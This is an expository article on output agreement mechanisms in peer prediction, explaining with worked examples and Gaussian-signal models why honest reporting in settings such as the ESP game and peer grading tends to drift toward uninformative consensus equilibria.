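# Why output agreement mechanisms drift toward uninformative consensus equilibria

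## What is an output agreement mechanism, and when is its consensus uninformative?

An output agreement (OA) mechanism is a rule for paying people to answer questions when the payer cannot check the answers. Two people separately complete the same task, such as labeling a photograph or grading an essay. If their answers match, both earn a reward; otherwise, neither does. OA is the simplest of the methods that economists and computer scientists call peer prediction. These methods score a person's answer against other people's answers because the payer has no verified answer, or *ground truth*, to score it against.

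If everyone in an output agreement mechanism gives the same fixed answer to every task, their answers always match, so they collect the full reward while the payer learns nothing. It is harder to explain why a group that starts out answering honestly would drift into this consensus. The explanation depends on how much each person's observation reveals about what the others observed.

### Paying for a match

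The ESP game made output agreement famous. It went online in August 2003, and *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) sets out its rules. The game pairs strangers at random, gives them no way to communicate and shows both the same picture. Each types words, and once both have typed the same word they score points and move on to the next picture. A session lasts two and a half minutes, with a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures. Up to six words on which earlier pairs agreed become "taboo words" for that picture, and neither player may type them. Players are told only that they must "think like each other", and are not asked to describe the picture.

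The labels were still good. In four months, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for about 294,000 images. Fifteen outside raters looked at twenty of the images, each with six labels. On average, they would have used 85% of the words to describe the picture to someone who could not see it, and they found fewer than 2% irrelevant. Von Ahn and Dabbish's explanation is that the picture is the only thing the partners have in common, so the easiest way to match a stranger is to type something about it.

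The explanation fails once players have something else in common. Von Ahn and Dabbish worried that a large group might agree, perhaps through a popular website, to type "a" for every image. Random pairing makes this harder, and they also planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree. If that happened, they would replace live partners with recordings of earlier games until the strategy stopped working.

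Agreement can become much less informative even when players don't collude. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, describe a program that plays the game without looking at the picture, by predicting the next label from the labels already attached. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. In the model in Jain and Parkes (2008), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose*, each player thinks of a handful of words for the picture, drawn either from the most common words alone or from a wider vocabulary, and then chooses the order in which to type them. If players just want to match early, the best reply to a partner who types only common words, starting with the most common, is to do the same, even though the model assumes that thinking harder takes no extra effort. Common words still convey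 something about the picture, though less than the players know, whereas typing "a" conveys nothing.

Peer grading is the other standard setting, where a match would earn marks or money instead of game points. In *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes describe online courses with tens of thousands of students and no corresponding growth in staff. Students grade each other's work, nobody scores the graders, and some submit minimal feedback without much thought. Under OA, a grader would earn a point whenever her grade matched that of another, randomly chosen grader of the same essay.

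Output agreement appeals to designers because it needs no answer key. Having staff grade the essays would defeat the purpose, and some questions, like how many stars a product deserves, have no correct answer. The rule is also easy to explain and "detail-free", meaning that a designer can run it without knowing how people's observations relate to one another. The early peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) needs that knowledge to compute its payments, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider it extremely unrealistic to suppose that a designer has it. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, add that output agreement works with any kind of answer. For example, two people who transcribe the same recording can each earn a fixed sum minus the number of edits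 that separate their transcripts. The discussion below mainly concerns the basic form, which pays 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

### The vocabulary of the game

Suppose two graders, Ruth and Omar, read the same essay. A *signal* is what a player privately observes about the task. Ruth's signal is either a poor impression of the essay (0) or a good one (1). Her *report* is what she tells the mechanism, and it can differ from her signal, as when she has a poor impression but enters a 1. A report can also be less specific than a signal. Waggoner and Chen give the example of an ESP game player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because the partner may not know the species.

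Ruth's *prior* is what she believes before she reads the essay. For example, she might believe that about half the essays in this course are weak, and that Omar is slightly more likely than not to form a good impression. Her *posterior* is what she believes after reading. A poor impression makes her think it more likely that the essay is weak, and therefore more likely that Omar had a poor impression too. Only her belief about Omar's impression matters for her pay, because she is paid for matching him, not for being right.

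The *information structure* is the joint probability distribution of the players' signals. For two graders reading many essays, it describes how often both get a poor impression, how often both get a good one, and how often they differ. The standard analysis assumes that the players know this distribution, but the designer does not need to know it.

A *strategy* is a rule that turns signals into reports, such as "report what you saw" or "always enter 1". A *best response* is a strategy that pays a player most, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* (here, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player expects to gain by changing strategy alone, given what they believe after seeing their signal. If Ruth and Omar both always enter 1, neither can do better by changing alone, so they are in equilibrium.

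In a *strict* equilibrium, every deviation lowers the deviator's expected reward. Both graders always entering 1 is a strict equilibrium, because a grader who switches to 0 loses the whole reward. If both graders instead toss a fair coin for each essay, Ruth matches Omar half the time whatever she does, so this is also an equilibrium, but she loses nothing by leaving it. Waggoner and Chen point out a practical reason for designers to want honesty to be strict. Ticking the first box on every question is easier than answering, and a player who earns the same either way may well do that.

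In an *uninformative equilibrium*, reports do not depend on signals. Examples are always entering 1, always entering 0, and tossing a coin. A designer learns nothing about the essays from such reports.

### A worked example

Shnayder and colleagues use a small model to show both the appeal of OA and its weakness. Each task is one of two equally likely types, which in the grading example are weak and strong essays. On the first type, each player sees signal 0 with probability 0.8 and signal 1 with probability 0.2. On the second, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Given the type, the players' signals are independent.

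Before reading, Ruth expects to see a 0 with probability

Pr(0) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

and a 1 with probability 0.55. The chance that both graders see 0 is

Pr(0, 0) = 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.325,

and the chance that both see 1 is

Pr(1, 1) = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.425.

Dividing each by the chance of seeing the signal in the first place gives Ruth's belief about Omar once she has read the essay:

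Pr(0 | 0) = 0.325 / 0.45 ≈ 0.72, and Pr(1 | 1) = 0.425 / 0.55 ≈ 0.77.

Suppose Omar reports honestly. If Ruth sees a 0, she matches him with probability 0.72 by reporting 0 and 0.28 by reporting 1. If she sees a 1, she matches him with probability 0.77 by reporting 1 and 0.23 by reporting 0. Honest reporting is her best response after either signal, and the same holds for Omar, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

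Two honest graders agree when both see 0 or both see 1, which happens with probability 0.325 + 0.425 = 0.75. Two graders who always enter 1 agree every time. The table gives Ruth's expected pay per essay for each combination of her strategy and Omar's.

| Ruth's strategy | Omar honest | Omar always 1 | Omar always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Always 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |

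Each entry on the diagonal is the largest in its column, so all three matching pairs are equilibria, and the two that convey nothing pay a third more than the honest one. (Ruth could also report the opposite of whatever she sees. Against an honest Omar that earns 0.25, and Shnayder and colleagues leave such label-swapping out of their analysis as unnatural.)

Effort makes the comparison worse for honest reporting. Suppose reading the essay takes Ruth effort worth *c* points, while entering a number without reading takes none. If Omar is honest, she earns 0.75 − *c* by reading and reporting honestly, and 0.55 by entering 1 unread, so she reads only if *c* is below 0.20. The designer can fix this by raising the reward. At 10 points a match, Ruth will read even if the effort is worth up to 2 points. But if both graders always enter 1, each now earns 10 points instead of 1, without reading at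 all. The larger reward gives each grader a stronger reason to be honest when the other is honest, but it also widens, in the same proportion, the gap between what honest graders earn and what they could earn by agreeing on a constant.

### When honesty is an equilibrium at all

Honesty was an equilibrium in that world because of a particular property of the numbers, and the property is easy to find. If everyone else is honest, a player who has seen signal *x* and reports *y* gets paid exactly when her peer saw *y*. Her expected pay is therefore Pr(*y* | *x*), as Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, note in a one-line proof. Reporting *x* is best for her if and only if *x* is the signal her peer most probably saw. For honesty to be a strict equilibrium, this must be true of every signal:

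Pr(*x* | *x*) > Pr(*y* | *x*) for every *x* and every *y* other than *x*.

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, call the condition *strong diagonalization*, because in a table of these probabilities, with the player's own signal down the side and the peer's along the top, the largest entry of each row must lie on the diagonal. Faltings and colleagues call it "self-dominating" and illustrate it with three possible answers:

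| Own signal | Peer saw x | Peer saw y | Peer saw z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| z | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A player who sees z expects a payoff of 0.5 from reporting z, 0.3 from reporting y and 0.2 from reporting x, so she reports z. The players can hold different beliefs, as long as each player's beliefs follow this pattern and everyone knows it.

The condition is natural when people observe the same thing. Two people who count the customers in one restaurant at the same moment should each expect the other to reach the same number. The condition is much less natural when people sample something variable, or when most people lean towards one answer. Faltings and colleagues describe a customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation. She may reasonably conclude that she received a bad unit and that most other buyers are satisfied. OA then pays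 her more, on average, for falsely reporting that she is satisfied than for reporting the truth.

A second world from Shnayder and colleagues puts numbers on the problem. The two types are again equally likely, but now signal 0 appears with probability only 0.4 on the first type and 0.1 on the second. In the grading story the graders are generous, and even a weak essay leaves most of them with a good impression. Signal 0 is fairly rare, with an overall probability of 0.25, and it is good evidence: a grader who sees it can be 80% sure that the essay is weak. Yet the chance that her peer also saw 0 is

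Pr(0 | 0) = (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.1²) / 0.25 = 0.085 / 0.25 = 0.34.

So even if everyone else is honest, after seeing a 0 she expects to earn 0.34 by reporting 0 and 0.66 by reporting 1. After seeing a 1 she also reports 1, since Pr(1 | 1) is 0.78. Her best response to honest peers is therefore to enter 1 on every essay, and once her peers reason the same way, nobody enters a 0. OA thus gives graders an incentive to withhold the 0s, which are the designer's most useful signal for identifying weak essays.

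Her observation raised her estimate of the probability that her peer saw the same thing from 0.25 to 0.34, but the common answer was still more likely. OA rewards the most likely answer and gives no credit for the increase, which is why *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes it as encouraging people to over-report the majority signal.

### Existence, pay and drift

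Discussions of OA often conflate three claims about the uninformative consensus that need separate arguments: that it is an equilibrium, that it gives a higher payoff than honesty, and that players move toward it.

A constant report is always an equilibrium under OA, whatever the information structure, because if everyone else enters 1, entering 1 matches with certainty. Other peer prediction mechanisms have uninformative equilibria too. Gao and colleagues explain that if nobody else's report depends on what they saw, a player has no reason to let hers depend on what she saw. The existence of such an equilibrium is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to reject OA in favour of another peer prediction mechanism, and it is no evidence about what people will do.

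Uninformative equilibria can pay more or less than honest reporting. Players who all give the same constant report earn the maximum, which honest players earn only if their signals never differ. Players who report coin tosses earn 0.5, less than the 0.75 that honesty earns in the first worked example. Higher pay matters most when players can talk to each other, or can work out together that a better-paid arrangement is available. It gives a player acting alone no direct incentive to switch. In the same example, if a grader starts entering 1 on every essay while her peers stay honest, her pay falls from 0.75 to 0.55.

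Drift concerns what happens when people are not exactly at an equilibrium, and in practice they never are. Some make mistakes, some are lazy, and others copy whatever seems to pay. In the generous-grader world, honest reporting breaks down at once because every grader with a poor impression gains by hiding it. The first worked example is harder to predict, since honesty and both constant reports are strict equilibria there and small deviations from any of them lose money. The outcome depends on how players adjust and how many deviate at the start. When Shnayder and colleagues simulated a population that gradually adopts better-paid strategies, play that began mostly honest could still end with everyone giving the same report. Frongillo and colleagues show that if graders perceive finer shades of quality than the two grades they may enter, the cutoff between a 0 and a 1 can also start to move,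 with each small shift giving the next group of graders a reason to switch.

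## Which reporting rules are equilibria when people see more than they can report?

So far Ruth has had two possible impressions of an essay and two grades, so she could simply report what she saw. Real graders notice far more. An essay may be excellent, decent with a weak ending, or barely passable, but the form still offers only two grades. Ruth has to decide where "high" begins, and she can no longer be honest in the earlier sense because neither grade states exactly what she saw. In *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (also titled *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*), Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) therefore examine whether a given rule for turning impressions into grades is an equilibrium. When impressions follow a bell curve, only three cutoff rules are equilibria, and two of them give every essay the same grade.

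### A model with fine-grained signals

Each player's signal is now a real number. In the grading story, it is a precise private assessment of the essay, with higher numbers for better work. All players' signals have the same prior distribution, and any two players who see the same signal hold the same beliefs about what a peer saw. Each player reports L ("low") or H ("high"), and OA pays for a match as before.

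A player using a *threshold strategy* with cutoff τ reports L if her signal is at or below τ and H if it is above. The designer may announce the cutoff. A teacher who wants good marks to be hard to earn would announce a high one. The cutoff can be infinite, in which case a player with τ = +∞ always reports L and a player with τ = −∞ always reports H. Frongillo and colleagues look for symmetric equilibria, in which every player uses the same cutoff.

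Their analysis needs two functions. Write X for a player's own signal and X′ for her peer's. Then

P(τ; x) = Pr(X′ ≤ τ | X = x)

is the probability that the peer's signal is at or below τ, given that her own signal is x. If the peer uses cutoff τ, this is the probability that he reports L. Ruth therefore earns P(τ; x) on average by reporting L, and 1 − P(τ; x) by reporting H. She does better with L when P is above 1/2 and with H when it is below.

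Setting τ equal to the player's own signal gives the other function:

G(x) = P(x; x) = Pr(X′ ≤ x | X = x).

This is the probability that a peer's signal is no higher than hers. Economists who study coordination games call it a *rank belief*, and Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, note that it is also the share of other players she expects to be below her. If G(x) is 0.7, Ruth expects 70% of graders to have liked the essay no more than she did.

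### The condition on the cutoff

Everyone using cutoff τ is an equilibrium if no player wants to switch reports after any signal. That requires two things:

- for every x at or below τ, P(τ; x) ≥ 1/2, so that L is a best response;
- for every x above τ, P(τ; x) ≤ 1/2, so that H is a best response.

Infinite cutoffs always satisfy both requirements because they are the constant reports, which are always equilibria. If τ = +∞, P equals 1 for every x, so the requirement on L holds, and the requirement on H holds trivially because no signal lies above τ. If τ = −∞, P equals 0 for every x, so the requirement on H holds, and the requirement on L holds trivially because no signal lies at or below τ.

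Finite cutoffs face a much harder test. Suppose that P(τ; x) changes continuously with x, meaning that players with nearly identical impressions hold nearly identical beliefs about their peers. If a finite τ is an equilibrium, then G(τ) must equal exactly 1/2. The proof is short:

1. Hold τ fixed. Players with signals just below τ report L, so for them P(τ; x) is at least 1/2. As x rises to τ, the limit of P is also at least 1/2.
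2. Players with signals just above τ report H, so for them P(τ; x) is at most 1/2. As x falls to τ, the limit is at most 1/2.
3. By continuity, both limits equal P(τ; τ), which is G(τ). A number that is at least 1/2 and at most 1/2 is 1/2.

A player exactly at the cutoff must expect half of the other players to have signals below hers. If she instead expects 60% of them to be below her, she also expects 60% of them to report L. A player whose signal is slightly higher expects almost the same, so she would do better to report L, yet the rule assigns her H.

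The same condition follows from calculus. Suppose everyone else uses τ and Ruth raises her own cutoff slightly, to τ + ε. Her report changes only when her signal falls between the two cutoffs, which happens with probability about f(τ)ε, where f is the density of signals. In that case she earns G(τ) by reporting L instead of 1 − G(τ) by reporting H, so her expected gain is about f(τ)(2G(τ) − 1)ε. She gains by raising her cutoff if G(τ) is above 1/2 and by lowering it if G(τ) is below 1/2.

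The converse needs one more assumption, because G(τ) = 1/2 concerns only the player at the cutoff, and players far from it might still want to switch. Frongillo and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to rule this out. The simpler is *monotonicity*, which means that P(τ; x) falls as x rises, so a player who thinks better of an essay always thinks a low signal from her peer is less likely. Any x above τ then has P(τ; x) ≤ P(τ; τ) = 1/2, which makes H a best response, and any x below τ has P(τ; x) ≥ 1/2, which makes L one. This compares both available reports at every signal, so no deviation is profitable, including those that don't use a cutoff.

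The weaker condition is *single crossing*, which requires P(τ; x) to pass through 1/2 once, from above to below, as x rises. P(τ; x) may rise in places as long as it stays on the same side of 1/2. The paper's example is a well-written essay with a number of em-dashes. A grader may like it better than a plainer essay but be slightly less sure that a peer would mark it high, because the peer might suspect that an AI wrote it. This is compatible with single crossing if she still thinks the peer is more likely to report H. Occasional gross errors by graders could have a similar effect. A grader with an extremely high signal may suspect that she has misjudged the essay, and so be less confident of a high report from her peer than a grader with a moderately high signal.

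Monotonicity is a mild assumption. Suppose each signal is a shared component plus independent private noise. Morris and Yildiz point out that if the noise is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density is concave, a higher signal always shifts a player's beliefs about others' signals upward. Normal and exponential noise are both log-concave.

Their investment game shows why OA cannot get rid of its constant equilibria. Not investing pays 0, and investing pays x + A − 1, where x is a player's private return and A is the share of others who invest. A player at the cutoff is indifferent, so her rank belief must equal her return. OA corresponds to a version in which every player's return is 1/2. Investing then beats staying out when more than half of the others invest, just as H beats L when a peer is more likely than not to report H. When returns vary, a player whose return is above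 1 invests whatever the others do, and one whose return is below 0 never does. If both kinds of player exist, neither "everyone stays out" nor "everyone invests" can be an equilibrium. OA has no such players because pay never depends on the quality of the essay. Even a grader who has just read the best essay she has ever seen earns nothing by reporting H if everyone else reports L.

### Signals on a bell curve

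Frongillo and colleagues work out the case in which player i's signal is

X_i = aZ + bZ_i,

where Z and all the Z_i are independent standard normal variables and a and b are positive. Z is the same for every reader of the essay and can stand for its quality. Z_i belongs to reader i alone and can stand for her taste or mood. The variance of a signal is a² + b², and the correlation between two players' signals is

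ρ = a² / (a² + b²).

If Ruth's signal is x, her belief about Omar's signal is a normal distribution with mean ρx and variance (a² + b²)(1 − ρ²), which simplifies to b²(1 + ρ). The mean is closer to zero than x is, because part of any unusual impression is Ruth's own noise, which Omar does not share. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

P(τ; x) = Φ( (τ − ρx) / (b√(1 + ρ)) ),

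G(x) = Φ( (1 − ρ)x / (b√(1 + ρ)) ).

*Global Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of lecture slides on coordination games, gives the same expression for G and also covers signals with a nonzero mean.

P falls as x rises, so monotonicity holds, and a finite cutoff is an equilibrium exactly when G(τ) = 1/2. Since Φ equals 1/2 only at zero, the only solution is τ = 0. The Gaussian model therefore has three threshold equilibria, at 0, +∞ and −∞, whatever the values of a and b. No other finite cutoff is an equilibrium because a player whose signal is at the cutoff expects her peer's signal to be closer to zero, and so probably below a positive cutoff or above a negative one.

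### Announcing a cutoff of 0.1

Let a = b = 1, so that ρ = 1/2. A player who sees x expects her peer's signal to average x/2, with variance 1.5. If the designer announces τ = 0, a player who sees 0.11 believes her peer will report H with probability about 0.52, so her best response is to report H.

Now suppose the designer announces τ = 0.1. The traditional analysis treats the players as if they had only two signals, H for anything above 0.1 and L for the rest. It then asks whether a player with an H should expect an H from her peer, and likewise for L. The probabilities are

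Pr(H | H) ≈ 0.648 and Pr(L | L) ≈ 0.685,

which the paper gives as 0.64 and 0.69. Both are well above 1/2, so honest reporting is a strict equilibrium of the two-signal model. The guarantee is even stronger than it looks. Zhang and colleagues show that under this condition honesty remains a best response to honest peers when a player's reward is any increasing function of her total score, such as a bonus for passing a certain number of matches. Each task pays either 1 or 0, so a report that raises the expected score on a task also raises the chance of getting the higher score.

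A player who sees 0.11 is in a different position. Her signal is above the cutoff, so the rule assigns her an H. But she expects her peer's signal to average 0.055, which is below the cutoff, and

P(0.1; 0.11) = Φ(0.045 / 1.225) ≈ 0.515.

Her peer reports H with a probability of only about 0.485, so she does better by reporting L, and the announced rule is not an equilibrium. Every player who sees a signal between 0.1 and 0.2 also does better by reporting L, since x/2 exceeds 0.1 only when x exceeds 0.2.

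| Player's signal | Report under the announced rule | Chance that a peer reports H | Report that pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | L | 0.312 | L |
| 0 | L | 0.467 | L |
| 0.11 | H | 0.485 | L |
| 0.2 | H | 0.500 | either |
| 0.5 | H | 0.549 | H |
| 1 | H | 0.628 | H |
| 2 | H | 0.769 | H |

### Why two signals hide the problem

The 0.648 is an average over everyone above the cutoff. Their signals average about 1.2, and a player who sees 1.2 has good reason to expect an H from her peer. The players who want to switch, those between 0.1 and 0.2, are about 6% of this group, too few to bring the average close to 1/2. The two-signal model assigns this average belief to everyone above the cutoff, so it overstates the confidence of a player who sees 0.11.

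Frongillo and Witkowski (2017), in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, divide the possible beliefs about a peer into regions, one for each report, according to which report has the highest expected payment. Honesty is an equilibrium when the belief that follows each signal falls inside the region for that signal. With two reports, a belief is the probability that the peer reports H, and under OA the border is at 1/2. In the two-signal model with τ = 0.1, the only beliefs are 0.315 after an L and 0.648 after an H, which lie on opposite sides of the border, so honesty is an equilibrium.

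With real-valued signals, the probability that the peer reports H rises continuously from near 0 to near 1 as the signal increases, so some signal must put it at exactly 1/2. The rule is an equilibrium only if that signal is the cutoff. With τ = 0.1, that signal is 0.2.

More careful graders would narrow the gap between the two numbers but not close it. In the Gaussian model, graders with signals between τ and τ/ρ want to switch. If the correlation between two graders' signals were 0.9 instead of 0.5, a cutoff of 0.1 would give only graders with signals between 0.1 and about 0.11 a reason to switch. Every cutoff becomes an equilibrium only when all noise disappears and every grader sees exactly the same thing.

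### What H and L can mean

The designer can no longer decide what the two reports mean. Suppose a teacher wants H to mark roughly the top 30% of signals, which with a = b = 1 calls for a cutoff of about 0.74. This rule is an equilibrium under the two-signal analysis, since Pr(H | H) is about 0.52 and Pr(L | L) is about 0.80. The same is true of every cutoff between about −0.86 and 0.86, so the teacher could apparently choose any share of Hs from 27% to 73%.

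With real-valued signals and a cutoff of 0.74, a grader exactly at the cutoff expects a peer to report H with probability only 0.38. Graders with signals between 0.74 and 1.48, about half of those who would report H under the rule, do better by reporting L. The only finite cutoff graders have reason to follow is 0, where half of all signals count as high.

That cutoff also depends on the class. If signals average m instead of zero, the finite equilibrium moves to m, since a grader at the cutoff must still think another grader's signal is equally likely to fall above or below it. An H then means only "better than the average signal in this course", and a grader who moved from a weak class to a strong one would have reason to mark the same essay down. Other signal distributions can have more than one finite equilibrium cutoff, but the distribution still determines where they are.

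How much this matters for a given announcement depends partly on how much a player gains by disobeying. With τ = 0.1, disobeying raises the chance of a match only from 0.485 to 0.515 for a player who sees 0.11. A grader who cares at all about following instructions might well ignore a gain of 3% of the reward. At a cutoff of 0.74 the gain is about 24%, which is harder to ignore. Small gains can matter too, because each grader who disobeys changes what the others should expect from a peer.

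The result also makes OA less "detail-free". The payment rule still requires no knowledge of the information structure, but the designer needs some to choose a cutoff that players will follow. The designer has to know where G crosses 1/2, and in the Gaussian model, with any other cutoff, some players do better by disobeying.

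## Why does a small error in the threshold grow until everyone reports the same thing?

If signals follow a bell curve and a teacher announces a cutoff of 0.1, graders with signals just above it have a reason to report L. Her rule is therefore not an equilibrium, but that doesn't show where the graders will end up. Perhaps only a few borderline essays change grade. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot settle this because, as Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, equilibrium is a static notion that does not explain how people who act independently arrive at one. Frongillo and colleagues therefore add time to the model and find that the cutoff keeps moving until every essay gets an L.

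### A few graders switch at a time

The teacher announces a cutoff τ(0). In each short period, a random fraction Δt of the graders reconsider, and each of them adopts the cutoff that pays her most against the others' current behaviour. Call this best response τ̂. Everyone else carries on as before, so the average cutoff becomes

τ(t + Δt) = (1 − Δt)τ(t) + Δt·τ̂(t).

As Δt shrinks towards zero, this turns into a differential equation:

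dτ/dt = τ̂ − τ.

The cutoff moves towards the best response, and it moves faster when the best response is further away. One unit of time is the average wait before a grader reconsiders. Sandholm's *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) calls this occasional switching inertia. It explains that in a large population, over a limited period, the random timing of individual switches averages out, so an equation without randomness can describe the group.

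The equation needs τ̂ to exist and to be a cutoff. Both follow if P(τ; x), the probability that a peer reports L, falls continuously and strictly as x rises, because the two reports then pay the same at only one signal. That signal is τ̂, and it satisfies

P(τ; τ̂) = 1/2.

A grader who best responds to a cutoff therefore always adopts another cutoff.

In the running example with a cutoff of 0.1, graders with signals between 0.1 and 0.2 do better by reporting L, so the best response is τ̂ = 0.2, twice the cutoff. A single move to 0.2 would do little damage, because only the essays in that range would change grade. But suppose a tenth of the graders switch to 0.2. The average cutoff rises to 0.11, which makes H slightly rarer and raises the best response to 0.22. The next tenth of the graders to reconsider adopt 0.22, which raises the average to 0.121 and the best response again. After twenty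 such rounds the average has reached 0.67, and after forty it is 4.5, a level that almost no essay exceeds.

### When errors grow and when they shrink

An equilibrium is *stable* if play returns to it after a small disturbance and *unstable* if play moves away. Let G(x) be the probability that a peer's signal is no higher than one's own signal x. Frongillo and colleagues show that the slope of G at the equilibrium determines whether it is stable. The proof compares two values of P for the same τ.

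1. By definition, P(τ; τ) = G(τ) and P(τ; τ̂) = 1/2.
2. Suppose G(τ) > 1/2. Then P is higher at τ than at τ̂. Since P falls as the signal rises, τ̂ must lie above τ, so dτ/dt is positive and the cutoff rises.
3. Suppose G(τ) < 1/2. By the same reasoning τ̂ lies below τ, and the cutoff falls.
4. Suppose G(τ) = 1/2. Then τ̂ = τ and the cutoff stays where it is.

At a finite equilibrium τ*, G(τ*) = 1/2. If G rises through 1/2 at τ*, the equilibrium is unstable, because G is above 1/2 just to the right of τ*, which pushes the cutoff up, and below 1/2 just to the left, which pushes it down. If G falls through 1/2, the cutoff moves back toward τ* from either side, and the equilibrium is stable.

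Raising the cutoff slightly has two opposing effects on the incentives of a grader whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. The borderline essay is now better, so she expects her peer to have liked it more, which favours reporting H. But the peer also needs a higher signal before he reports H, which favours reporting L. The equilibrium is stable if the first effect is larger and unstable if the second is.

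When signals follow a bell curve, the second effect is always larger. If the cutoff rises by 0.1, the borderline grader's estimate of her peer's signal rises by only 0.1ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two graders' signals. As long as graders disagree at all, ρ is below 1, so her estimate rises by less than the cutoff.

### The speed of the drift on a bell curve

Frongillo and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model the equilibrium at 0 is unstable and that the cutoff tends to plus or minus infinity from any other finite start. They do not write out the path, but it follows from their equations. In that model P(τ; x) equals 1/2 when x = τ/ρ, so the best response is τ̂ = τ/ρ and the equation of motion becomes

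dτ/dt = (1/ρ − 1)τ, with the solution τ(t) = τ(0)·exp((1/ρ − 1)t).

The error grows exponentially. With ρ = 1/2 and a start at 0.1, the cutoff at time t is 0.1 × eᵗ. The table shows the results for a = b = 1. Its last column shows how often two graders' reports would match if they had read two unrelated essays.

| Time | Cutoff | Share of reports that are H | Match rate, same essay | Match rate, unrelated essays |
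|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 47.2% | 66.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 42.4% | 67.3% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 30.1% | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 2.01 | 7.8% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 5.46 | 0.006% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Little changes in the first unit of time, and most of the change comes between times 2 and 4. A grader's average pay per essay is the match rate times the reward, so it rises from two thirds of the maximum to almost all of it. Over the same period, the grades stop reflecting the essays. At the start, two graders of the same essay match 17 percentage points more often than graders of unrelated essays. The difference falls to 3 points by time 3 and is gone by time 4. A teacher who judged how carefully her graders worked by their match rate would think they were improving.

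Each grader decides only how to grade borderline essays, without colluding or aiming at a consensus. At the start, a grader who changes her cutoff from 0.1 to 0.2 gains about 0.0005 of a reward per essay on average, whereas the eventual gain is about 0.33. Nearly all of that eventual gain comes from other graders' switches, which she does not control and need not foresee.

The starting point determines which consensus the group reaches. If a teacher announces a cutoff above 0 because she wants H to be hard to earn, eventually no one reports H. If she announces one slightly below 0, eventually everyone does. Announcing exactly 0 would work in principle, but 0 represents the average signal, which a teacher can only estimate. A better estimate delays the consensus only slightly because the error grows exponentially. If ρ = 1/2, an error ten times smaller delays it by only 2.3 units of time.

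Noisier signals make the drift faster. The next table gives cutoffs in standard deviations of the signal so that the three cases are comparable. Each case starts at the cutoff where 47.2% of reports are H.

| Correlation ρ | Best response to cutoff τ | Growth rate | Time for the cutoff to double | Time until 1% of reports are H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10τ | 9 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 2τ | 1 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
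| 0.9 | 1.11τ | 0.11 | 6.2 | 31 |

Graders whose signals correlate at 0.9 still drift to a constant report, but 81 times more slowly than graders whose signals correlate at 0.1. A course that lasts only a few units of time might end before anyone notices the drift.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest modeling effort as a reduction in a grader's private noise, and remark that low-effort graders seem the most likely to move the threshold. The Gaussian formulas are consistent with this. If grader i's own noise has size bᵢ, her best response to a cutoff τ is (1 + bᵢ²/a²)τ, whatever the noise of her peers. With a = 1 and everyone else using a cutoff of 0.1, a low-effort grader with bᵢ = 2 moves to 0.5, while a high-effort grader with bᵢ = 0.5 moves only to 0.125. The low-effort grader moves further because she knows that her strong impressions are mostly noise.

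### What happens at the extremes of other distributions

The instability does not depend on the bell curve. Frongillo and colleagues prove a general version that restricts only very low and very high signals. Suppose there are two signals, x₁ < x₂, such that

- G(x) < 1/2 for every x at or below x₁, and
- G(x) > 1/2 for every x at or above x₂.

If G is smooth and P(τ; x) falls as x rises, both constant reports are stable and at least one finite equilibrium is unstable.

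G is below 1/2 at x₁ and above 1/2 at x₂, so it must rise through 1/2 somewhere between them, and by the slope test the equilibrium at that point is unstable. G exceeds 1/2 at every cutoff above x₂, so a cutoff there rises without limit, with no equilibrium to stop it, towards everyone reporting L. In the same way, a cutoff below x₁ falls without limit, towards everyone reporting H.

The condition requires only that a grader with an extreme impression should think it extreme. Someone who has just read what she thinks is the best essay of the year should expect most other readers to have liked it less. Frongillo and colleagues expect the condition to hold in most reasonable settings. The theorem doesn't determine what happens in the middle, where G may cross 1/2 several times and some of the crossings may be stable. But it does show that the two constant reports remain equilibria whatever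 happens there, and that a sufficiently extreme cutoff always ends in one of them.

Frongillo and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to expect only stable equilibria in practice. A designer never knows the distribution of signals exactly, so she will always miss an unstable equilibrium by a little. The argument is convincing if the dynamic describes how people behave, but that assumption is the weakest part of the case.

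### Averages and mixtures

Frongillo and colleagues concede that their equation is not strictly the correct update for best-response dynamics. When a tenth of the graders switch their cutoff from 0.1 to 0.2, the population becomes a mixture, with nine tenths at 0.1 and one tenth at 0.2, and a grader should best respond to that mixture rather than to a single cutoff of 0.11. They defend the shortcut as simple and natural because they care about where play ends up, not its exact path. They also suggest another reading, in which graders make small, error-prone adjustments and those near the threshold change the most because they have the strongest incentive.

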